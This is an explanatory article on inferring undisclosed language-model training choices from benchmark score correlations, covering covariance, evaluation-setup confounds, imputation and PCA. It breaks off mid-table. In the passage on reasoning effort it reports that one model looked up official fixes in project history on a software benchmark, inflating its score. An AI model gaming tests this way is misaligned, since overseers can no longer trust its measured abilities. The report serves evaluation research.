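# Inferring undisclosed training choices from how language models' benchmark scores correlate

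## What benchmark scores could reveal about undisclosed training

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good and the answers useful. The developer then tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming or medicine, and publishes the scores. Developers publish much less about the training itself, so outside researchers have many test results but little information about what produced them. If the scores of one company's models rise and fall together in a different way from those of another's, can researchers use that difference to infer a training choice the company has not disclosed?

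### Training stages and model families

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it web pages and computer code. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions.

Everything after that is post-training. It often begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people or other models compare responses to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, such as writing a program that passes its tests or giving the correct final answer to a mathematics problem. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Developers combine and repeat these stages in different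 ways. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model.

The word "family" has two meanings in this field, and what can be inferred depends on which one is meant. A developer family consists of the successive or differently sized models that one developer releases under one name. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the word in roughly this sense for its 77 base models from 21 families, including Meta's Llama 2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A base-model family consists of all the models fine-tuned from one base model, often by people with no connection to its developer. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) represents such a family as a tree, with the pretrained model at the root and each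 fine-tuned model linked to the one it started from.

The three Llama 2 base models belong to one developer family, but each is the root of its own base-model family. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shares the GPT name with many earlier models, but according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is not a fine-tune of any of them.

All members of a base-model family share the same pretraining, so real differences in ability among them must come from post-training. In a developer family, pretraining and post-training usually change together from one release to the next, so a pattern in the scores could come from either. The base-model family therefore looks like the better unit of study, but its membership is less certain. Model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face let uploaders name the base model, but Ogawa and colleagues point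 out that this is optional and that the platforms have no way to verify it. This uncertainty has led to interest in fingerprints, which are measurable features of a model's weights or outputs that persist in models derived from it.

### What developers disclose and what they withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides the broadest count of disclosures, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. All the companies except Midjourney, which makes images, publish evaluations of their models' capabilities. Seven list the capabilities they set out to improve in post-training, and seven disclose which other models theirs depend on, for instance as a teacher in distillation. About half describe the stages of training and the aim of each. Only AI21 Labs and IBM release the code and prompts outsiders need to reproduce the capability evaluations,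 and no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests.

The average total on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect stricter scoring, since Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and tightened others. Stricter scoring doesn't explain the differences between companies as easily. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and methods, IBM earned every point, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned three at most. Companies can disclose this information, but most of the prominent ones choose not to.

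The documents that accompany newer models also give more space to results than to training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, but its account of training data and process fits on one. Anthropic writes there that the model learned from a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models. It says post-training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should act. It also mentions paid workers who choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic gives no proportions there and doesn't name the other models. The capability results take up about forty pages, with separate headings for software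 engineering, long documents, web research, medicine, office work, biology and more.

Fable 5.2 followed two months later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improvements in "coding, reasoning, and vision". But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new model's card and found no meaningful change in its summary of training (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

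OpenAI's documents are somewhat more informative, but only because there are more of them. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives exact results, such as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions little beyond diverse, filtered datasets and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. In its training summary, which follows a European Union template, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), the highest option on the form. It names the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, along with specialised internal models and unnamed third-party models. The specialised models may supply examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, image understanding, safety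 and evaluation. OpenAI does not disclose how much of the training went to coding and how much to instruction following, which is what an observer would most like to infer.

### Covariance and correlation

The inference uses a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The invented example below has six models from two developer families.

| Model | Family | Coding | Maths |
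|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 40 | 60 |
| A2 | A | 50 | 70 |
| A3 | A | 60 | 80 |
| B1 | B | 60 | 40 |
| B2 | B | 70 | 50 |
| B3 | B | 80 | 60 |

Covariance measures whether two columns move together. For each model, take the distance of its coding score from the average coding score and multiply it by the distance of its maths score from the average maths score. The covariance is the average of these products:

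cov(X, Y) = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)

It is positive when models that do better than average on one benchmark tend to do so on the other, and negative when strength on one goes with weakness on the other. Its size depends on how widely the scores spread. Correlation removes that dependence by dividing by the two standard deviations, and so always lies between −1 and +1:

corr(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (sd(X) × sd(Y))

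Dividing by the standard deviations also discards information. Suppose family A's coding scores rose by 15 points per model instead of 10, and its maths scores were as before. The covariance within the family would rise from 66.7 to 100, but the correlation would stay at +1, so an observer who looked only at correlations would miss the faster progress in coding.

### From a training choice to a pattern, and back again

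A training choice, such as spending more reinforcement learning on programming tasks, can change several abilities together. The model writes better code, and perhaps also gets better at finding errors and using software tools. Models with more of this training then score higher on every benchmark that draws on those abilities, so the scores correlate across models. An observer starts from this correlation and infers the training choice.

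The forward direction is simple algebra. Let z be the amount of some kind of training that each model receives, and suppose that z is unrelated to everything else that affects the scores. If each unit of it adds a points to coding and b points to maths, it contributes

a × b × var(z)

to the covariance of the two, where var(z), the variance, measures how much z differs from model to model. Training that helps both subjects pushes the covariance up. Training that helps coding at the expense of maths pushes it down.

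If a company gives every model in a family the same amount of this training, var(z) is zero, and so is the training's contribution within the family. A developer could therefore favour coding heavily for years without leaving this kind of trace, as long as it never varied the amount. The choice might still show if it changed how fast coding scores improve as models grow, as in the example of 15 points instead of 10.

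Inferring training choices from a correlation is much less reliable than predicting the correlation from known choices. Many combinations of a, b and var(z) could produce the same correlation, and other causes, most of all scale, also contribute to it. Ruan and colleagues found that general capability rises steadily with training compute within a developer's model family. Because bigger models do better at nearly everything, coding and maths scores should have a strong positive correlation within a family even if its developer made no unusual choices. Analysts therefore try to remove the general factor, the single dimension along which models improve on nearly everything together, and study the residual profile, the strengths and weaknesses that remain. They noticed a component in these profiles that sets Claude models apart from others.

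### Average profiles, within-family covariance and shared errors

Differences between model families can show up in three kinds of evidence, which writers sometimes confuse. A family's average profile is its mean score on each benchmark. For example, family A might average 50 in coding and 70 in maths, while family B averages 70 and 50. Within-family covariance describes how scores on different benchmarks vary together across the models in one family. Shared errors occur when two models give the same wrong answer to a question.

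Pooling all the models in one table mixes up average profiles and within-family covariance. The law of total covariance separates them. With F for the family and E for an average, it reads:

cov(X, Y) = E[cov(X, Y | F)] + cov(E[X | F], E[Y | F])

In words, the total covariance equals the average covariance inside the families plus the covariance of the family averages.

In both subjects, the three models in family A score 10 points below, at, and 10 points above the family average. Multiplying each model's two deviations gives 100, 0 and 100, which average 66.7. The same calculation for family B also gives 66.7. Within each family, the points lie on a straight rising line, so the correlation is +1.

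The mean across all six models is 60 in both subjects. Family A's average is 10 below that mean in coding and 10 above it in maths, and the product of these deviations is −100. Family B's average is 10 above in coding and 10 below in maths, which also gives −100. The between-family covariance is therefore −100, and adding the within-family covariance of 66.7 gives a total of −33.3. The scores in each subject have a variance of 166.7, so the pooled correlation is −33.3 / 166.7, or −0.2.

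Within each family, coding and maths scores rise closely together. The pooled correlation is slightly negative only because family A is better at maths and family B at coding. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would wrongly conclude that the two skills compete slightly for effort.

In this example, A and B also have identical covariance within families, and whatever their developers did differently appears only in the average profiles. A study that looked only at covariance within families would therefore miss the difference.

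Conversely, two families can have the same average profile but different correlations. Suppose family C has scores of 40/80, 50/70 and 60/60. Its average profile is the same as family A's, but its within-family covariance is −66.7 and its correlation is −1. A developer might produce such a series by holding general capability fixed and moving effort from maths to coding with each release, and the averages would not reveal this. Three models are very few for estimating a correlation, however. Two models with different scores on both tests always have a correlation of +1 or −1, whatever their training, and adding a third does not make the estimate much more reliable. Ruan and colleagues remark that open models usually come in only three to five sizes.

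Detecting shared errors requires the models' answers to individual questions, because a score matrix records only totals. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail on about nine questions (30% of 30%). If they also picked among the three wrong options at random, they would agree on the same wrong answer about three times. Twenty agreements would be far more than chance predicts, but the cause need not be a common teacher or ancestor, since some questions are hard for every model and some have a wrong option that nearly every model tends to pick. Neither the models' average scores nor a covariance would reveal this overlap, because two models can share many mistakes or none whether or not their totals match.

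### The choices an observer might want to infer

An emphasis on agentic coding or mathematics is the most obvious training choice that benchmark scores might reveal. In agentic coding, a model works on a software task over many steps, running programs and correcting its own work, whereas an ordinary coding test requires one short answer. If a developer concentrated on agentic coding, its models should do better on several agentic coding benchmarks than their general capability predicts. Seven of the companies in Wan and colleagues' index name the capabilities they targeted in post-training, which allows at least a rough check. But more code in pretraining could produce the same strength.

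Benchmark scores could help show whether a model was distilled from another model, and from which one. A student may pick up some of its teacher's strengths and weaknesses, giving the two similar score profiles. Shared errors should be stronger evidence than similar totals, because fewer training histories lead to the same odd mistakes. But two models trained on the same flawed web page may repeat its error even if neither learned from the other.

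Preparing a model for a particular test should have a narrower effect, raising its score on that benchmark but not on others that require the same skill. This can happen without cheating. A developer can train on the test task, which means using knowledge of the task, such as its format or typical problems, without training on the test questions themselves. Observers have little information with which to check their suspicions, because none of the 13 companies adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests.

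How much a developer emphasised instruction following may be the hardest of these choices to isolate. Many benchmarks mark an answer wrong if its format is wrong, even when its content is correct. A model that follows instructions closely will therefore score higher in maths, medicine and law without knowing more about them. In a score matrix, this looks much like a gain in general capability, so an analyst who removes the general factor may also remove the evidence of the training choice.

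## Assembling a table of scores that can be compared

Unlike the invented score matrices above, real ones are mostly empty, and the scores in a single column often come from different versions of the test. An analyst has to decide whose scores to accept, which settings to allow, what to do about empty cells and how to treat scores near 0 or 100%. Each decision can hide correlations that training choices caused or create spurious ones.

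### Where the scores come from

A common starting point is the Benchmarking Hub of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch uses the Hub to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for general capability. By Epoch's current count, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 of those benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

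The Open LLM Leaderboard is the richest source of scores for base-model families. Anyone could submit an open model, and Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 from 2023 on before archiving the project. The leaderboard never included closed models, and it lacks the newest open ones.

Developers' own tables are the most current, but they mix scores from different sources. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. The developers reran every comparison model under one setup in only eight of these reports, and they copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere in 22.

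Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, combined all these kinds of source. They collected the official documents for a few recent models, added every other model mentioned there, and repeated this until they found no new names. Then they filled gaps from leaderboards. The resulting table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. When sources disagreed, they preferred the developer's release announcement and used leaderboards last. That rule is reasonable for predicting missing scores, which was their purpose, but it makes families harder to compare. If each developer's models have that developer's own numbers, a difference between two families may be due to different testing setups.

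### One protocol or many

The same model can score very differently under different evaluation setups. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU under one evaluation harness (the software that presents the questions and marks the answers) and 48.8 under another. Newer models have the same problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, in an NVIDIA report and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard.

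Scores on agentic tests also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Limits on computing resources, such as memory, affect scores too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only these limits. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest. The engineers advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match.

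Some tests are less fragile. Epoch compared its own scores for eight leading models from different developers with published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points. For an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, Anthropic reported 65% on the same test, while Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs. Still, pooling scores from several sources seems much safer for question-and-answer tests than for agentic coding tests, where many of the interesting training choices would show up.

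A little algebra shows what the damage looks like. Suppose the setup adds u points to a model's true coding score X and v points to its true maths score Y. The covariance an analyst calculates is then

cov(X + u, Y + v) = cov(X, Y) + cov(u, v) + cov(X, v) + cov(u, Y)

If a developer tests all its models in the same way and the setup helps them equally, u and v are constants and the last three terms vanish. The within-family covariance is then right, although the family's average profile is wrong. If the setup changes from one release to the next, the extra terms remain and look like an effect of training. Analysts can rarely correct for this afterwards, because the settings are usually missing. Batzner and colleagues assembled results for 22,235 models in 31 reporting formats. Averaged over the formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and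 only 23% give the limit on output length.

### Reasoning effort and token budgets

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and users can choose how much. Each score therefore describes a model at a particular reasoning setting. The setting's effect varies by benchmark and by model, and both kinds of variation can distort correlations.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models at the UK AI Security Institute. They let the models resubmit answers and raised the token budget far above the usual published level. The average gains were:

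| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

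The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. Even so, if a score matrix mixes models tested with large budgets and models tested with small ones, scores on the top two tests in the table will rise and fall together across those models, while scores on the two software tests will hardly change. An analyst could easily mistake this pattern for a plausible training emphasis on mathematics and expert knowledge.

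Using the same setting for every model can also favour one family. In *ReasonLab* (2026), switching reasoning on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 on multiple-choice questions but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. A table that used the no-reasoning scores would therefore put GPT-5.4 much further behind than a table that used the reasoning scores. The names of the settings don't help much in matching them either. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared eight models, including GLM-5.2, whose lowest reasoning level is called "high".

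Raising a model's effort setting can change what its benchmark score measures. Sun and colleagues found that on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix in the project's stored history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so the original score partly measured the use of leaked answers. On Terminal-Bench, the same model solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at very high effort, but they ran each task only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

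A tight limit on output can reverse a ranking. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four models between 64 and 4,096 tokens per question and marked unfinished answers wrong. On school-level maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B led at 4,096 tokens with 94.9%. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen-3 32B still hit the limit on 59.7% of questions at 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3, so Qwen's low score there is little evidence of how well it can answer science questions.

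The two main ways of choosing one score per model on each benchmark both have drawbacks. Epoch takes the model's highest score at any setting, so one row can combine a maths score at maximum effort with a coding score at medium effort. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one configuration per model, usually the one its developer features, so the developers decide how much effort each family gets.

A single low-effort score can produce a false difference between model families, as an invented example shows. Families D and E each have three models, and the models are identical in ability. Running them at low effort lowers their maths scores by 20 points and leaves their coding scores unchanged. The analyst finds high-effort scores for every model except E3, the newest in family E, which has only a low-effort score.

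| Model | Effort | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | high | 40 | 50 |
| D2 | high | 50 | 60 |
| D3 | high | 60 | 70 |
| E1 | high | 40 | 50 |
| E2 | high | 50 | 60 |
| E3 | low | 60 | 50 |

In family D the correlation between coding and maths is +1. In family E it is exactly 0, because E1 and E3 have the same maths score and opposite deviations in coding. One wrong setting produced this whole effect. E's developer did nothing different, though a reader could easily conclude from the scores that it neglected maths in its latest release.

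### Ceilings, floors and the logit transform

A benchmark stops separating models once they get nearly everything right. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are close to the best score anyone has achieved and the gaps between them are within measurement error. By their index, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show saturation. A very hard test also reveals little about how models differ if they all score close to zero.

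Correlations shrink at either end because real differences get squeezed while some noise remains. If r is the share of the variance in a test's scores that reflects real differences, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

If GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are treated as independent trials, the random error in a model's score is about 3.6 points at 50% correct and 1.8 points at 93%. Suppose the real scores in one family centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and those in a stronger family centre on 93% with a standard deviation of only 2 points. Then the reliability r is about 0.95 for the weaker family and 0.55 for the stronger one. If the true correlation with a perfectly measured second test is 0.9 in both families, the analyst will see 0.88 in the weaker family and 0.67 in the stronger. The stronger family's skills will look more independent of each other,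 even though its training did not cause the difference.

The usual remedy for the squeezing is the logit transform, which replaces a percentage score s with

logit(s) = log(s / (100 − s))

The logit transform replaces each percentage with the logarithm of its odds. Going from 98% to 99% adds about 0.7, the same as going from 50% to 67%, because both steps roughly double the odds of a right answer. The transform keeps differences near 0% and 100% from being understated, but it also magnifies noise there. On a 100-question test, one extra right answer adds 0.04 at 50% and 0.7 at 98%. The logit is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts first move such scores slightly inward by an arbitrary amount. A perfect score becomes 5.3 if they move it to 99.5% and 6.9 if they move it to 99.9%. With only a handful of models per family, that choice alone can change a correlation noticeably.

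The lowest and highest meaningful scores are not always 0 and 100%, either. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, and a test with faulty questions can't yield 100%. Epoch rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable result as 1. Some scores then fall below zero. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, worse than guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required format. The logit of a negative score is undefined, and raising the score to just above zero would make a formatting problem look like extreme ignorance of science.

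It is safer to leave out tests on which a family's scores are bunched near the top or bottom of the scale. Epoch includes a model in its index for a single subject, such as mathematics, only if the model has at least two scores between 5% and 95%.

### Missing scores and imputation

After merging duplicate versions of models and benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23.3% of the table's cells filled. Raising the minimums to 20 and 12 increases the filled share to 47.8% but leaves 41 models and 69 benchmarks. Stricter filters remove the least-tested models first, and these may be the smaller or older models needed to estimate a family's covariance meaningfully.

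The alternative is imputation, which means estimating the missing scores from the others. The simplest method fills each gap with the benchmark's average. Those cells then have no deviation from the mean and add nothing to the covariance, which pulls correlations towards zero. BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, works on logit scores and estimates the score of model m on benchmark b as

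overall mean + offset for m + offset for b + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are two numbers fitted for the model and v₁ and v₂ two fitted for the benchmark. To test it, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, which is impressive for so sparse a table.

This kind of imputation is very poorly suited to inferring training choices, because it fills every gap with the score a model would get if it followed the common pattern. A developer's unusual emphasis on agentic coding, for example, is a departure from that pattern, so it will be missing from the filled-in cells unless the few fitted numbers happen to capture it. Completing the 84-by-133 table adds 8,568 estimates to 2,604 real scores, so correlations calculated from the completed table would mostly reflect the imputation formula.

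The error figure also comes only from published scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) points out, for a similar method, that when scores are naturally missing, there are no true values to check the predictions against. Developers may leave out results that make a model look bad, and a method fitted to published scores would tend to predict values that are too high for those missing results.

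### How strongly benchmarks correlate

Without imputation, an analyst can compare two benchmarks only on the models that have scores on both. Epoch's analysis of the Hub does this, using a set of benchmarks in which every pair shares at least five models (Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another). It uses Spearman correlations, which compare the models' ranks instead of their scores. A logit transform doesn't change the ranks, so raw and logit scores give the same correlations. Near a benchmark's ceiling, however, the ranks are largely noise.

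The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. The gap of 0.11 might reflect distinct skills, but it is small compared with what all the tests have in common. Individual correlations are also very uncertain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that pairs of benchmarks in their table often share only 5 to 12 models. A correlation of 0.73 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.98 with five models, and from 0.27 to 0.92 with twelve.

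Epoch also warns that correlations depend on the time span the tested models cover. Its scores for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test, so this benchmark correlates highly with others that cover a long period. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, whose order can easily change from test to test. Similarly, a developer whose tested models span four years will tend to show higher correlations than one whose models all appeared last year, even if both trained them in the same way.

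### What to ask of a score table

Anyone who claims a difference between model families should list the harness, scaffold, reasoning effort and token limit behind each score. If the scores come from several sources, they should also rerun at least a few models from each family under one setup and show that the difference persists. Rerunning agentic tests is expensive, but without those reruns a difference of a few points is very weak evidence that the families differ.

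Each correlation should come with the number of models it is based on, broken down by family. A total of twelve shared models can look adequate even when nine come from one developer.

The analyst should also report the result with and without imputed scores. If the difference appears only in the completed table, the imputation probably created it. If it appears only in the observed scores, imputation may have hidden a real difference, or the difference may be false and due to the small number of models with both scores. Only more test runs can show which explanation is right.

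## Separating general capability from what remains

Once the scores are comparable, an analyst can remove the general factor, usually with principal component analysis, factor analysis or item response theory. These methods separate the general factor from the rest of the variation differently, so the choice of method affects what the analyst finds in what remains.

### Principal component analysis

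The first component in principal component analysis (PCA) is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and the procedure continues until no variance is left. The invented table below is small enough to work through by hand.

| Model | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 |
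|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 39 | 41 | 29 | 31 |
| Q | 43 | 37 | 53 | 47 |
| R | 47 | 53 | 57 | 63 |
| S | 71 | 69 | 61 | 59 |

First subtract each test's average, which is 50 in every column. Model P's scores become −11, −9, −21 and −19. Then calculate the covariance of every pair of tests:

| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 155 | 145 | 105 | 95 |
| Coding 2 | 145 | 155 | 95 | 105 |
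| Maths 1 | 105 | 95 | 155 | 145 |
| Maths 2 | 95 | 105 | 145 | 155 |

Each component's weights are an eigenvector of this second table, which means that multiplying them by the table only scales them. For the weights ½, ½, ½, ½, the first row gives ½ × (155 + 145 + 105 + 95) = 250, and so does each of the other rows. That is 500 times the original weight, so this component has a variance of 500. The four tests have a total variance of 4 × 155 = 620, so the first component accounts for 81% of it. The weights ½, ½, −½, −½ give a second component with a variance of 100, or 16% of the total. A component that separates the tests numbered 1 from those numbered 2 accounts for the last 3%.

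A model's score on a component is the weighted sum of its deviations. On the first component, P, Q, R and S score −30, −10, 10 and 30, which ranks them from weakest to strongest. On the second, they score 10, −10, −10 and 10. P and S differ most in general capability but lean towards coding by the same amount. Suppose one developer made P and S and another made Q and R. The first developer's models then average 55 in coding and 45 in maths, and the second's average 45 and 55. The second component is this difference between the developers' average profiles, although the calculation didn't use any information about who made which model.

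Residual profiles are relative, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose extra training raises a model's scores on two coding tests by 10 points each and leaves its scores on two maths tests unchanged. Its first component goes up by 10, which accounts for 5 points on each of the four tests. Subtracting those points leaves the model 5 points up in coding and 5 points down in maths. Half of the coding gain is counted as general capability, and the model seems to have a new weakness in maths although its maths scores haven't changed.

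Analysts usually divide each test's scores by their standard deviation before running PCA. Every test then has a variance of 1, so tests with widely spread scores don't dominate the components.

### Factor analysis

PCA accounts for all the variance in a table, including measurement noise and whatever is peculiar to one test. Factor analysis sets that part aside. It models each standardised score as

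score on test j = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + eⱼ

Here f₁ and f₂ are the model's values on hidden factors, the loadings λ measure how strongly test j depends on each factor, and eⱼ is the part of the score unique to that test. If the factors and unique parts are all uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between tests j and k equals λⱼ₁λₖ₁ + λⱼ₂λₖ₂ + …. The method selects the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

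Suppose a larger table of the same four tests shows a correlation of 0.8 between tests of the same subject and 0.6 between tests of different subjects. Two factors can reproduce these correlations. Every test has a loading of 0.84 on the first factor. The coding tests have loadings of +0.32 on the second factor, and the maths tests have loadings of −0.32. Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 within a subject and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 across subjects. The remaining 0.2 of each test's variance is unique to it.

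This example also shows why percentages from different papers are hard to compare. PCA on the same correlations gives the first component 75% of the total variance. Factor analysis gives the first factor 0.7 out of the 0.8 that the tests share, or 87.5% of the common variance. A reader who doesn't notice that the denominators differ will wrongly think the second analysis found a stronger general factor.

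### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its Capabilities Index applies the theory to language models. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%. If a model at 150 scores 69% on WeirdML, its residual there is 10 points.

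Epoch's index has two advantages for studying residuals. It is fitted only to the scores that exist, so missing scores don't have to be filled in. Its S-shaped curve also allows for floors and ceilings, whereas PCA on raw percentages assumes that scores rise linearly with ability. If an easy test and a hard test measure the same ability, scores on the easy one rise first and level off while scores on the hard one are still climbing. PCA needs an extra component to fit that bend, and an analyst could mistake that component for a separate skill. But the index gives each model only one capability number, so it assumes a single dimension and can't be evidence that there is only one.

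### How many components are real

A table of random numbers also has a largest component, because some columns correlate by chance. In parallel analysis, the analyst checks for this by generating many random tables the same size as the real one and calculating their components. The analyst keeps a component of the real table only if its variance exceeds a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the variances of the random components of the same rank.

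Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard whose operator tests every model under one harness. The snapshot had scores on all twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, so Zhu did not have to fill in missing scores. Each benchmark's standardised scores have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12. The first component accounted for 9.53 of that, or 79.4%, compared with 1.79 in random tables. No other component accounted for more variance than its counterpart in random tables.

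Ruan and colleagues had found a very similar figure two years earlier. In their table of 77 base models and eight benchmarks, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasised maths and coding, and the third emphasised mainly programming. These were base models, so a programming component can appear in a score matrix even when the models don't differ in instruction tuning or preference tuning.

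Ruan and colleagues built their observational scaling laws on these components. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from training compute, usually within one family. Theirs gives each model a short list of capabilities S, which are its component scores, and links them to compute C through

S = θ log(C) + ν

Each model family has its own θ and ν, but all models share the weights that connect S to the benchmarks. Within each family that kept the same training recipe, the first component closely followed the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9. When fitted on weaker models, the law predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks.

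Later studies mostly confirmed the dominant component, but its size depends on which tests and models are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used only five benchmarks and 19 models, found that the first component explained 90%. That paper also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of harder academic knowledge, so two tests can be almost uncorrelated even when one component explains most of the overall variance.

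Later work also measured how much of the general factor follows model size or time. Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates. Date alone accounted for about half the variation in the general factor (R² of 0.505). Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. A smaller general factor remained, and the economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, still didn't form a separate factor.

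### The Claudiness component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is the best-known attempt to interpret what remains after accounting for general capability. It used the data behind the Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time, but kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It took each model's best result across reasoning settings and applied a logit transform. It then filled each missing score with a weighted average from the five models with the most similar known scores, and ran PCA on the completed data.

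The first component held about half the variance, much less than in Ruan and colleagues' table, which had fewer and more conventional tests. All its weights were positive and fairly even, with GPQA Diamond highest at 0.30. In the parallel analysis the second component was only borderline. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work at a simulated firm | 0.42 |
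| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |
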